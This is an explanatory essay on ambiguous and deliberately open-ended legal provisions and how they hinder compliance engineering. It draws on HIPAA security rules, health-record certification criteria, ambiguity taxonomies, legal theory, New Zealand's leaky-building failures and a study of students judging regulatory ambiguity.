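# Ambiguous and deliberately abstract regulation as a barrier to compliance engineering for AI-enabled systems

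## What makes a legal provision ambiguous, vague or abstract

Compliance engineering is the work of building a system that meets its legal duties, in a way that lets its makers show that it does. For software, including products that contain a machine-learned model, those duties come from texts in ordinary language, with words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative". These words are too indefinite to program directly, so somebody on the team has to decide what they mean for the system, write the decision down in a form that a tester can check, and defend it if a regulator asks. Otto and Antón (2007), in *Addressing Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering*, surveyed some fifty years of attempts to turn legal texts into something that system developers can use.

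A provision of the Security Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) shows the difficulty. The rule applies to health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the firms that handle patient data for them. Section 164.306(a)(2) requires them to protect their electronic patient information against "any reasonably anticipated threats or hazards" to its security or integrity. An engineer building a hospital's records system has to work out which threats those are. Stolen laptops and ransomware surely count. A flood in the server room may count, depending on where the hospital is. It is unclear whether the provision covers an attacker who exploits a flaw that nobody has yet published.

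The rule does not list threats, but its current text, in eCFR's *Security standards*, names factors that an organisation must weigh when it chooses security measures: its size, complexity and capabilities, its technical infrastructure, the cost of the measures, and the probability and criticality of the risks. Most of these help an organisation decide how to defend against a threat. Only probability and criticality help much in deciding whether a threat counts at all, and the rule gives no figure for either.

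### Which texts bind

Congress used the phrase "reasonably anticipated" before any agency did, in section 1173(d) of the Social Security Act, which HIPAA added. That section is part of a statute, a law passed by a legislature. It required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to adopt security standards, which HHS did in a regulation, a set of detailed rules that an agency issues under powers from the legislature. Statutes and regulations are both legally binding. *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, 2014) cites HHS fines ranging from $1.5 million to $4.3 million for HIPAA violations.

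The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that issued the Security Rule, printed a long commentary before the binding text, answering about 2,350 public comments. Many commenters had read the examples in the draft as obligations. CMS replied in *Health Insurance Reform* (2003) that the examples "do not describe mandatory measures" and might not even show the best way to comply.

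Guidance is advice on how to comply, from the agency or others. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes a practical guide to the Security Rule for organisations of all sizes. Such guides can be crucial to a developer early in a design, but Otto and Antón warn that the guides lack the legal standing of the regulation and may even contain misinterpretations of it. Court rulings on what a provision means carry more weight, but in 2007 there were very few on information security and data privacy.

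A technical standard is a specification from a standards body. Following one is voluntary until a law or contract makes it compulsory, and US regulators often use "incorporation by reference" to do this. The federal rules for health-record software in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) adopt the July 2009 release of SNOMED CT, a coded clinical vocabulary, in this way. The word "standard" can mislead engineers who read HIPAA, because the Security Rule uses it for its own binding provisions. CMS had called these "requirements" in its 1998 draft and changed the term to match the statute. "Implementation specifications" sit below these standards and are labelled either "required" or "addressable". An organisation must still assess whether an addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate for it, and adopt the measure if so. If not, it must document why and adopt an equivalent measure if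 that would be reasonable.

To engineers, a requirement is a statement of what a system must do or be, in a form that someone can check. "The system locks a session after ten minutes without input" is a requirement because a tester can check it with a stopwatch. §164.306(a)(2) is not a requirement in this sense, because no test could establish that a system withstands every threat its owner should have foreseen. To get from the provision to a requirement, a team has to interpret the provision for its own system.

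### Four kinds of unclear wording

People call a legal text "ambiguous" in at least four different situations, and the engineer's next step depends on which of them it is.

In the narrow sense that linguists use, a wording is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings that a reader can list and choose between. The draft Security Rule used the word "workstation", and one commenter worried that it covered only fixed terminals, not laptops. CMS resolved this with a definition that names laptops, desktops and any other device "that performs similar functions".

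After that repair, the word was general, which means it had a single meaning that covered a broad range of cases. The definition clearly includes both laptops and desktops. The Security Rule is general in the same way when it permits "any security measures" that serve the purpose, which may include encryption or a locked door. General wording leaves engineers a choice to make, but they don't have to work out what it means.

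A word or phrase is vague when it has borderline cases. Massey and colleagues use the example "Fred is tall". The sentence is true if Fred is a North American man of seven feet and false if he is five feet two, but at some heights in between, reasonable people disagree. Measuring Fred more precisely would not settle the disagreement. "Similar functions" and "reasonably anticipated" are both vague. Under the first, for example, it is arguable whether a networked infusion pump is a workstation.

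An incomplete provision leaves out a detail that the reader needs, even if every word in it is clear. Massey and colleagues give the example of a fresh pasta recipe that calls for combining flour, eggs and salt but gives no quantities. Similarly, §164.306(a)(2) does not specify who should do the anticipating or what information they should use. A later paragraph of the same section requires the organisation to review its measures "as needed" but sets no interval.

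One phrase can have several of these problems at once. "Reasonably anticipated threats" is ambiguous in the narrow sense because it could mean either the threats that this organisation anticipated or those that a reasonable organisation would have anticipated. A lawyer would almost certainly choose the second reading, because under the first, a hospital that never looked for threats would owe its patients nothing. But the phrase is still vague under the second reading, because the team has to decide which threats a reasonable hospital would anticipate.

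Linguists distinguish ambiguity in the narrow sense from vagueness and generality, because a vague or general statement has one broad meaning. Engineers mostly do not make this distinction. They usually use IEEE 830, a recommended practice for software requirements from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, under which a specification is unambiguous only if each requirement in it has a single interpretation. Massey and colleagues therefore count vague and incomplete statements as ambiguous, since these have no single, clear interpretation.

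The single-interpretation test is crude as linguistics, but it makes sense for engineering, because two programmers told to "log the user out after a reasonable time" will build two different products, whatever a linguist calls the fault. In compliance engineering, "ambiguity" without a qualifier therefore means any feature that leaves a provision without one clear reading. The test fits law less well than software documents, because engineers can rewrite an unclear sentence in their own specifications but not in a regulation. It can show them that a legal provision is unclear, but they need another way to resolve it.

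### Six types, with examples from one regulation

Massey and colleagues drew on software engineering, law and linguistics to develop a taxonomy of six types of ambiguity, which they applied to 45 CFR §170.302. This regulation listed functions that electronic health-record software needed for certification. Doctors and hospitals had to use certified software to claim federal payments under the HITECH Act of 2009. ONC, the HHS office for health information technology, later removed the provision to avoid confusion with other agencies' rules, as it explains in *2011 Edition*. ONC's *Guidance for the removal of the 2011 Edition EHR certification criteria* gives 1 March 2015 as the removal's effective date. The provision is still a good example because it told software developers directly what to build.

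| Type | Definition | Words in §170.302 | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word or phrase has several valid meanings | (d) "medication history for longitudinal care" | A complete history in a particular arrangement, or a shorter one for a particular purpose? |
| Syntactic | The grammar allows several parses, regardless of context | (f) "electronically record, modify, and retrieve a patient's vital signs" | Does "electronically" apply to all three verbs or only to "record"? |
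| Semantic | The sentence has several interpretations in its context, though words and grammar are clear | (j) "electronically compare two or more medication lists" | Compare them for length, cost or drug interactions? Lists of one patient or of several? |
| Vagueness | The statement admits borderline cases or relative interpretation | (h)(3) "attribute, associate, or link a laboratory test result" | Must the records always appear together, or is a shared identifier enough? |
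| Incompleteness | The sentence gives too little detail for the meaning that the reader needs | (a)(2) "Provide certain users with the ability to adjust notifications" | Which users, and what adjustments? |
| Referential | A reference confuses the reader in its context | (n) "each meaningful use objective with a percentage-based measure" | Which objectives are these? The paragraph does not name them. |

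The types overlap, as Massey and colleagues acknowledge, and a sentence can be ambiguous in a way that fits none of them. Paragraph (j) could as easily go under incompleteness, since it gives no purpose for the comparison.

Two of the examples look weaker when read with the rest of the regulation. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the opening sentence of §170.302 already requires the software to perform all the listed functions "electronically", so it makes very little difference which words the adverb modifies in paragraph (f). Requirements researchers call this kind of ambiguity innocuous because only one of the possible interpretations is reasonable. A nocuous ambiguity has at least two reasonable interpretations and is likely to mislead somebody. Massey and colleagues did not draw this distinction in their study because it takes legal knowledge, which they could not assume their participants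 had. A working team needs the distinction to avoid spending its lawyer's time on innocuous ambiguities.

HHS intended software to satisfy paragraph (h)(3) if it attributed, associated or linked the result. Some cases of linking may be borderline, but the wording is largely general, giving developers a choice of method. The taxonomy has no type for generality, so a clause that gives developers freedom can get the same label as one whose meaning is open to dispute. A team that adopts the six types would benefit from marking general wording separately.

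### Accident or design

The six types classify what is unclear in a sentence, but not whether the drafter intended it to be unclear. Otto and Antón distinguish intentional ambiguities, which allow the law to be general, from unintentional ones. They trace this distinction to Layman Allen, an early advocate of symbolic logic in legal drafting. They consider the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in §164.306(a)(2) a likely example of intentional ambiguity.

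The evidence supports "likely" but little more. CMS wrote that it had framed the Security Rule "in terms that are as generic as possible", chiefly so that changes in technology would not make the rule obsolete. It declined to define "risk", saying that people generally understand the word. It also left "small" and "rural" undefined, although the statute required it to consider small and rural providers and about as many commenters wanted definitions as opposed them. These choices show that CMS was comfortable with open wording, but the particular phrase came from Congress, and an agency's account of its own drafting is only indirect evidence of what a legislature meant some years earlier.

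The history of §170.302 contains clearer cases of both kinds. An interim version of January 2010 required software to list patients by criteria that included "specific conditions" and to output their "clinical information". Commenters asked whether a condition meant a diagnosis, and whether clinical information included the entire medical history. HHS agreed that readers could interpret the terms in multiple ways, which it had not intended. In the final version of July 2010, it replaced them with four named items: the problem list, the medication list, demographics and laboratory results.

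Paragraph (p) of the same regulation required software to let authorised users access patient records "during an emergency". Here too, a commenter asked what "emergency" covered. This time HHS refused to define it, saying that the decision depended on the facts of the case, state and federal law, and each organisation's own policies. It left the paragraph unchanged. A developer therefore could not tell from the text when the emergency override should grant access until a hospital had decided.

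When an ambiguity is accidental, the drafter usually had a meaning in mind, and until the text is corrected, the engineer's task is to discover that meaning by asking or by reading the official explanation. If the drafter left the provision open on purpose, someone else has to decide what it will mean in practice. Massey and colleagues suggest that engineers may be able to do this themselves in some cases, for instance by reading "reasonable security practices" as a specific government or industry security standard. They would send every unintentional ambiguity, and any intentional one that the engineers cannot resolve, to a legal expert. This perhaps leaves too much to engineers, since deciding that a given standard counts as "reasonable" practice is itself a legal judgement.

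Under HIPAA, the regulated organisation is the first to decide what an open-ended provision requires. Several commenters on the draft Security Rule objected that this left the real standards to the discretion of the organisations that had to follow them. CMS answered that organisations could choose their own technology under the standards but could not "make their own rules". That answer holds for a choice between two encryption products, but it is less convincing for §164.306(a)(2), because deciding which threats a hospital ought to foresee is not a choice of technology. The hospital makes that decision before it builds anything, and a regulator or a court may disagree with it years later, after a breach.

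## Why lawmakers leave provisions abstract on purpose

Lawmakers know that open wording leaves organisations such as that hospital guessing, and they often choose it anyway. The alternative is a bright-line rule, such as a speed limit, whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance. With an open-ended norm, such as "drive with reasonable care", whoever later applies it decides what it requires in a particular case. Lawyers call such norms "standards", which are different from technical standards.

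### Wording that outlasts its technology

Suppose the drafters of the HIPAA Security Rule had required hospitals to encrypt patient records with a specific algorithm. When they published their draft in August 1998, the obvious candidate was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government had approved in 1977. A month before the draft, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had used a purpose-built machine to find a DES key in 56 hours. NIST withdrew DES in 2005. A rule naming DES would have held hospitals to a broken cipher until the agency amended the text, and the Security Rule took more than four years to go from draft to final version.

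A duty to use "reasonable encryption" doesn't need amending when technology changes, because what counts as "reasonable" depends on what competent people currently do. DES might have satisfied the duty in 1990 but clearly would not have in 2005. Lawmakers call a text technology-neutral when it sets a duty without naming or favouring a technology. *Modeling Regulatory Ambiguities for Requirements Analysis* (Massey, Holtgrefe and Ghanavati, 2017) describes the benefit as "interpretive resilience". The drawback is that nobody announces when a cipher stops being reasonable, so a hospital that installed DES in 1995 would have had to notice the change itself.

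### Cases nobody foresaw

Familiar objects can also raise unexpected questions about what a rule covers. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that legal words have a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones.

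Hart later wrote of the "open texture" of legal language, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. It means that a word can be clear in every case met so far and still be unclear in a new one. In 1958, for example, nobody had to ask whether a delivery robot was a vehicle. Hart added that lawmakers have not decided what they want in cases they have not imagined. A council that banned cars for the sake of quiet has not weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, and it has no policy on such cars until the question arises.

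No drafter can eliminate open texture. Even a list such as "cars, motorcycles and lorries" has it, and a list is harder to apply to new things than a general word, because a judge cannot easily add an item to it. With a general word, a later reader can at least ask whether the new thing causes the harm that the council wanted to prevent.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review*, doubted that even a rule's core meaning was settled. He imagined local patriots who wanted to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller largely accepted the penumbra but disputed that language alone fixes a core, since nobody could say whether a ban on vehicles excluded the truck without asking what the ban was for.

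Cases as odd as the truck are rare, and a reader who treats cars as vehicles will hardly ever be wrong. Fuller's point applies more strongly to a phrase like "similar functions" in the Security Rule's definition of a workstation. Whether a networked infusion pump counts probably depends more on whether someone could use it to reach patient records than on how much it resembles a laptop.

### Leaving the decision to others

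Sometimes lawmakers can foresee the cases but think someone else should decide them. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) asked 137 congressional staff who work on drafting federal statutes, nearly all of them lawyers, the same 171 questions. Of these staff, 91% said the wish to delegate decisions to agencies was a reason for ambiguity. One said of anything related to technology, "You leave it up to the agency".

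Almost all respondents (99%) said that drafters intend agencies to fill gaps in implementation details, but only 28% said the same of major policy questions. Trust in the agency also mattered. One respondent recalled that drafters wrote the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 very specifically because they knew the agency had problems. Another said that Congress is more specific in criminal law and gives agencies more discretion in "complex areas like healthcare", a description that fits HIPAA.

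An agency can also delegate, by pointing to a technical standard or by leaving the choice to the regulated organisation. Courts decide whatever remains unsettled. For forty years after *Chevron* (1984), US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means. The Court accepted that Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The change may not alter drafting habits much, since Gluck and Bressman's respondents mostly denied that *Chevron* was why they left things ambiguous.

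### Agreement on words alone

The most widely recognised reason in the survey was the need for consensus, which 99% of the staff accepted. One group of legislators might want every clinic to encrypt its records, while another wants to spare clinics the expense. If neither has the votes, both can vote for "appropriate safeguards", and each can tell its supporters that it won. The dispute then moves to the agency that writes the detailed rules, or to a court.

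Large majorities also named the complexity of the issue (93%) and lack of time (92%). The percentages count the people who recognised a reason, not how often it applies, and with all four above 90% the ranking means little. Lack of time does not fit neatly into the distinction between intentional and unintentional ambiguity, because a drafter who knows that a clause is unclear and would have fixed it with more time has neither overlooked the problem nor wanted it.

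### Making evasion harder

Under a bright-line rule, people know exactly how far they can go. A driver who goes 50 km/h in thick fog obeys a 50 km/h limit but defeats its purpose, so traffic law also requires reasonable care.

In the best-known engineering example, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2015) treated the affair as a caution about rules that prescribe a result and let the manufacturer choose the means.

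Volkswagen's cars met the numerical limit in the laboratory, but the US regulations also prohibit "defeat devices", defined as devices that make emission controls less effective in conditions that one may reasonably expect in normal driving. This definition outlawed Volkswagen's trick without regulators having to imagine it in advance. Regulators still had to discover the trick themselves, which took years and would have been necessary under any wording.

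### Kaplow's comparison of costs

Open wording shifts work from lawmakers to everyone who has to follow or apply the law. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyzed this trade-off in economic terms. A precise rule typically takes more work to create, because someone has to research and settle its content beforehand. An open-ended standard typically takes more work to apply, because people have to work out its content each time they plan their own conduct or judge someone else's. Which takes less work overall therefore depends largely on how often the law applies.

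Suppose that a bright-line rule costs 100 units to write and 1 unit per application, while an open-ended norm costs 20 to write and 3 per application. After *n* applications, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the norm 20 + 3*n*. The two totals are equal at *n* = 40.

| Applications | Bright-line rule | Open-ended norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 50 |
| 40 | 140 | 140 |
| 100 | 200 | 320 |

On these figures, a lawmaker should write a precise rule for a situation that arises thousands of times in much the same form, such as parking or the format of a tax return. Writing a precise rule is not worth the effort for a situation that arises ten times, differently each time.

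Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A court applying an open-ended norm might reach the ideal answer years later, but the norm might still have had little influence on a firm that could not afford to predict that answer.

The break-even calculation leaves out several things that matter for software, including technical change. The rule saves 2 units per application, so if new technology forces the lawmaker to rewrite it at the full cost of 100 units, the new version needs 50 applications to recover that cost. If rewrites come more often than every 50 applications, the open-ended norm is cheaper in the long run, however many applications there are in total.

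Errors can have the same effect. A bright-line rule covers some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct, which Kaplow discusses as over- and underinclusiveness. Suppose the rule gives the wrong result in one case out of ten and each mistake does 20 units of harm. That adds an average of 2 units per application. The rule now costs 3 per application, the same as the norm, so it never makes up for its higher drafting cost. This assumes that people who apply the norm make no mistakes, which favors the norm.

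Precedent, however, reduces the work of applying an open-ended norm. Once a court has ruled that a practice is unreasonable, the next firm can read the ruling instead of starting afresh. After many rulings, the norm can work much like a set of bright-line rules.

The sum also combines costs that different people pay. The legislature bears roughly the drafting cost, which is 100 for a precise rule or 20 for an open-ended norm regardless of *n*, while firms and courts bear the rest. If legislators consider only their own costs, they will choose the open-ended norm even for a law that applies a million times. Robinson (2013), in *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations of Ambiguous Statutory Provisions*, argues that something like this happens in Congress and calls it a "legislative market failure". If so, lawmakers' deliberate choice of open wording is little evidence that they chose well.

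### Regulating by results: New Zealand's leaky buildings

Performance-based regulation is more abstract than technology-neutral regulation. The law states a result, and the regulated firm chooses how to achieve it. The law may express that result as a number, as with vehicle emissions, or as an open-ended phrase such as "adequate". The case for this approach is mainly economic, because a firm that finds a cheaper or better method can use it at once, without waiting for the lawmaker to approve it.

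Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* recounts that New Zealand's building industry had been complaining about heavy-handed rules since the late 1970s, and that the Building Act 1991 was supposed to make room for innovation. The new performance-based code, in force from January 1993, let a builder either follow an "acceptable solution", a prescriptive design that the law deemed compliant, or propose an "alternative solution". The local council or a private certifier had to approve an alternative solution if satisfied "on reasonable grounds" that it met the code.

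From the mid-1990s, a Mediterranean style of house became popular, with flat plastered walls and no eaves. Builders often fixed the cladding directly to untreated timber, with no cavity to let water drain. Heavy, wind-driven rain got in through cracks and joints, could not get out, and rotted the frames. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 dwellings built from 1992 to 2008 were affected. Its consensus forecast was 42,000, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

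The Building Industry Authority, the national regulator, commissioned an inquiry in 2002. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) recorded complaints that the "vagueness" of the code's clauses on durability and external moisture made them very difficult to administer. Inspectors wanted guidance on what "adequate" and "satisfied on reasonable grounds" meant. One comment in the report was that people shy away from what is too difficult. Inspectors shifted their effort towards areas such as structure, where the code's clause came with highly prescriptive acceptable solutions and detailed criteria for checking alternatives.

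That contrast is the most useful evidence in the report for anyone who writes or implements an abstract duty. Both clauses belonged to the same performance-based code and were enforced by the same officials, but only one gave the officials something definite to check against. However, the inquiry drew on confidential interviews and did not measure how inspectors spent their time.

Mumford (2011), in *Best Practice Regulation*, attributes the failure to the people and institutions around the code. Under the old system, committees of technical experts made the decisions, mostly through small changes to existing standards. The new system left decisions to councils, certifiers, designers and builders, who lacked the expertise to judge an untried combination of cladding, timber and climate. No one systematically collected information on how the new buildings performed, so the regulators learned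 of the problem late.

Other factors besides the open wording contributed to the leaks. Hunn and colleagues concluded that no single group was wholly at fault. They described severe cost-cutting, sites with more than 50 subcontractors, and councils that measured staff by how fast they issued consents. They also criticised an official document that specifically accepted sealants as a way to weatherproof joints. Builders widely treated this as a sufficient minimum, and the inquiry saw much damage that came from relying on it. Precise guidance can be wrong, and then everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. Layton cites the political scientist Peter May, who thought that the leaks would have happened under prescriptive rules too, as they did in British Columbia, but that someone would probably have caught them before they became a crisis.

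Layton also disputes the size of the loss. He converts the $11.3 billion to 1991 prices, discounts it at 8% a year and subtracts the failures he thinks would have occurred anyway. After adjustments for tax and non-residential buildings, about $1.4 billion remains. A productivity gain of about 1.8% on the $77.44 billion of building work done between 1993 and 2005 would have covered that. But he seems to discount the repair costs and not the building work, and discounting both would raise the necessary gain to a little over 3%. He also leaves out harm to health because it is hard to quantify. Nobody knows whether the gain occurred, but the calculation shows that a spectacular failure is not enough by itself to determine whether a performance-based law was worth having.

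### Objections to open duties, and the replies

The oldest objection to abstract provisions is that people deserve fair notice of what the law demands. In the United States this is a constitutional principle, and under the void-for-vagueness doctrine courts strike down a law if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926).

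The vagueness doctrine applies most strictly to criminal laws and laws that restrict speech. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to estimate the risk in an imagined typical version of each crime, with no indication of how much risk was enough. The Court added that it did not doubt laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. In *Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside* (1982), it had already held that business regulation faces a more lenient test, because businesses can be expected to consult the law in advance and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. A duty to guard against "reasonably anticipated threats" would therefore very likely survive a challenge, but it could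 still leave engineers with no indication of what to build.

Abstract provisions can also be enforced unevenly, because officials can read the same words differently. New Zealand's designers complained to the Hunn inquiry about many authorities with varying views. Defenders of open duties reply that a central body can settle disputes, as the Building Industry Authority had the power to do, but someone has to bring the dispute first. A council happy to approve a leaky design and a builder happy to have the approval had no reason to bring one.

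Uncertainty can also make people too cautious. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court warned that unclear laws lead citizens to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than clear ones would. Hunn and colleagues heard that many designers stuck to acceptable solutions and gave up cheaper designs because they could not tell what an alternative had to achieve. For cladding, however, the inquiry found that alternative solutions had become too easy to get approved. Bright-line rules also waste effort when they cover cases that do no harm, but a clear rule would have been less likely than the New Zealand code to produce excessive caution and excessive laxity at once.

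Small firms have particular trouble with open-ended duties. A hospital chain can pay a lawyer once and use the answer at fifty sites, while a single clinic pays nearly the same for one. Mumford notes that small and medium-sized firms are often said to value certainty "here and now". He proposes a safe harbour, which is a specified way to comply that the regulator will accept, while leaving firms free to comply in other ways. New Zealand's acceptable solutions worked like this, and harmonised standards under EU product law have a similar role. Safe harbours that cover current technology help small firms, but the New Zealand documents had little on modern cladding.

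The hardest objection for defenders to answer is that the power to decide what an abstract duty requires may pass to somebody the legislature never had in mind. New Zealand's councils could not assess every new cladding system themselves, so they came to depend on product appraisals and on "producer statements", in which the applicant's side vouched for the work. Hunn and colleagues called this dependence "less than satisfactory" and recommended that the regulator set criteria for appraisals and accredit or audit the bodies that made them. Using outside expertise is a main reason to delegate, but it becomes dangerous when the lawmaker does not choose or supervise the experts. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) asks regulators to look closely at how they will enforce this approach and to compare it with the alternatives, not to abandon it.

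### How far anyone can show that abstraction was deliberate

The reasons above explain why lawmakers might choose open wording, but showing that they did so in a particular provision takes evidence. The obvious place to look is the material that accompanies the law. EU legislation opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the articles that follow. Recital 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, states that protection should be "technologically neutral" so that nobody can circumvent it by changing technique. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that Article 32, which requires "appropriate" security measures, was deliberately left open.

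A recital of this kind establishes a general policy, but it does not prove that the legislators considered each open-ended term in the articles. Recitals also come out of the same negotiations as the articles, so a vague recital may simply record the same compromise.

In the United States, the comparable material is legislative history: committee reports, debates and earlier drafts. Gluck and Bressman's respondents from both parties considered it the most important tool of interpretation after the text. They said Congress sometimes uses it to signal which gaps an agency should fill. Some judges refuse to rely on it, so a court may disregard a statement in a committee report even if the statement is good evidence of what the drafters wanted.

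Inferring intent from the wording alone is riskier. If one section of a statute contains a precise figure and the next uses the word "appropriate", a careful reader will suspect that the difference is deliberate. Courts often reason this way, presuming that a legislature uses words consistently. Many drafters in the survey knew of that presumption but did not follow it, partly because different committees write different parts of the same statute. They did not consult dictionaries either. Drafters also cannot always tell which words will cause trouble. Gluck and Bressman point to Supreme Court cases about "charge", "percentile" and "student", none of which looks like an open-ended term.

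A deeper difficulty is that legislators who vote for the same text may have no shared intention about what it means. Suppose three legislators vote for a duty to take "reasonable" security measures. One believes the word lets a firm consider cost, another believes it does not, and the third has never thought about it. All three intended to enact the word, but they had no common intention about cost, so research into their papers cannot uncover one. A real legislature has hundreds of members, most of whom did not write the text. Bressman and Gluck, in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, the second report on their survey, found that staffing, committee structure and procedure shape the details of statutes more than courts' interpretive rules do.

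Manning (2015) argues that even this survey does not remove the doubt about collective intent. The staff could give valuable descriptions of their own practices, but a drafter's purpose does not become Congress's purpose just because Congress passed the bill. Courts still speak of "legislative intent", but they usually mean a purpose that a reasonable reader could find in the text and its context, whether or not most members had it in mind.

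For compliance work, two claims that people tend to conflate need to be kept separate: that lawmakers wanted a provision to stay open, and that they wanted the open term to have a certain meaning. The first can have decent support, for example if lawmakers rejected an amendment that would have defined the term. The second is much harder to support, and if the provision was a compromise, there may be no meaning that lawmakers jointly intended. Both claims are easier to support for agency regulations, because a single body issues them and US law generally requires it to explain its reasons. For example, HHS refused to define "emergency" in the health-record rules and printed its reasons alongside the refusal, which is about as clear a record of deliberate abstraction as an engineer is likely to find.

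## What studies show about engineers reading legal texts

Engineers reading a regulation for the first time seldom have the agency's commentary alongside it. They have to notice that a word such as "emergency" is unclear before they can look up why HHS left it undefined. Researchers have rarely tested how well people notice such ambiguity. The most detailed test is the 2014 study in which Massey and colleagues tried out their six-type taxonomy of ambiguity on §170.302, the certification rule for health-record software.

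### Seventeen readers, one regulation

The readers came from a graduate course on privacy technology, policy and law at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Eighteen students volunteered, and the researchers excluded one who had answered for only five of the 23 paragraphs. Of the other 17, nine described themselves as technologists, more interested in building software than in law or business. The researchers grouped the remaining eight, seven business analysts and one legal analyst, as "policy analysts".

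The students learned the six types of ambiguity in one class, with a paragraph of the HIPAA Security Rule as a worked example, and reviewed them briefly in the next. They then had 50 minutes to work through the 104 lines of §170.302. For each paragraph, they noted the line and type of every ambiguity they saw and circled those they believed the drafter had intended. They also stated whether software engineers should be able to build software that complied with the paragraph.

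Students marked an average of 33.47 ambiguities each, or about one for every three lines. Vagueness was the most common type, averaging 9.82 per student.

| Type | All students | Technologists | Policy analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 9.8 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| Incompleteness | 9.0 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Referential | 6.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Syntactic | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Lexical | 2.6 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Semantic | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
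| Other | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The two groups marked almost the same total but differed in what they noticed. Policy analysts found over four times as many lexical ambiguities, while technologists found 1.8 times as many incomplete statements. The technologists' result fits their training, since engineers learn to look for missing details in specifications. But the groups were small, and the technologists' counts of incomplete statements varied widely (mean 11.4, standard deviation 10.3), so one or two students could have produced the gap.

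The totals show that people can find many possible ambiguities in a short regulation when asked to look for them, but they are a poor estimate of how many would cause trouble at work. The form had a box for each type of ambiguity, which encouraged students to write something in it, and the totals include readings that no developer would act on. For instance, paragraph (q) requires software to end a session "after a predetermined time of inactivity". Most students objected that the phrase was vague or incomplete, but one pointed out that "time" could mean a time of day, so that the software would log everyone out at a set hour. The 50-minute limit, however, may have lowered the totals. One student marked 55 ambiguities in the first eleven paragraphs and none in the last twelve.

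### How far the readers agreed

To measure agreement on the counts, Massey and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It compares how much scores vary from one item to another with how much they vary among people scoring the same item:

ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance among readers of the same item)

An ICC of 1 means that all readers give an item the same count, and a value near 0 means that the count depends almost entirely on the reader. The ICC for the counts by type was 0.316, so the text accounted for slightly under a third of the variation and the readers for the rest. Researchers conventionally call this "fair" agreement.

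For yes-or-no judgements, the study used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. Let *P* be the proportion of pairs of readers who agree, averaged over all the items. Let *Pₑ* be the proportion who would agree if everyone answered at random with the same overall mix of yes and no. Then:

κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *Pₑ*)

Kappa is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts. The students' kappa was 0.0052 on whether engineers could implement a paragraph, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.788). About 72% of the judgements were "yes" and 28% "no", so two readers answering at random in those proportions would agree roughly 0.72² + 0.28² = 60% of the time, and the students agreed about that often. The policy analysts' kappa was −0.124, so they agreed slightly less often than chance predicts.

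The students agreed only slightly more on whether a paragraph was ambiguous at all (κ = 0.0446). All of them found paragraph (h), on laboratory results, ambiguous, and all but one said the same of paragraph (a), on drug interactions. They agreed little on the other 21.

Both statistics also fall when the items resemble each other. If all 23 paragraphs were about equally hard to implement, kappa would be near zero however carefully the students read, because there would be no real differences for them to agree on. Either way, a project manager would have learned very little about which paragraphs to send to a lawyer by asking one of these students.

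Massey and colleagues did not check the answers against an expert's. They argued that ambiguity is subjective, so if a reader finds a statement ambiguous, no expert can prove it clear. This gives too much weight to the reader's judgment, because a court will normally consider only reasonable readings, and the closing-time reading of paragraph (q) is not reasonable.

There is, at least sometimes, a right answer about whether an ambiguity was intentional. Thirteen of the 17 students marked the emergency-access paragraph as intentionally ambiguous, and HHS's published refusal to define "emergency" shows that they were right. But that paragraph was an easy case, and the students agreed little on the number of intentional ambiguities across the whole regulation (ICC = 0.141). They had to guess at intent because they had no drafting history to consult.

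### From noticing an ambiguity to deciding what to build

The researchers also checked whether students had marked an unintended ambiguity in the paragraphs they thought engineers could not implement. The analysis covers 299 of a possible 391 judgements (17 students on 23 paragraphs) because some students left parts of the form blank.

| Student's judgement of the paragraph | Marked an unintended ambiguity | Marked none | Total |
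|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers cannot implement it | 74 | 9 | 83 |
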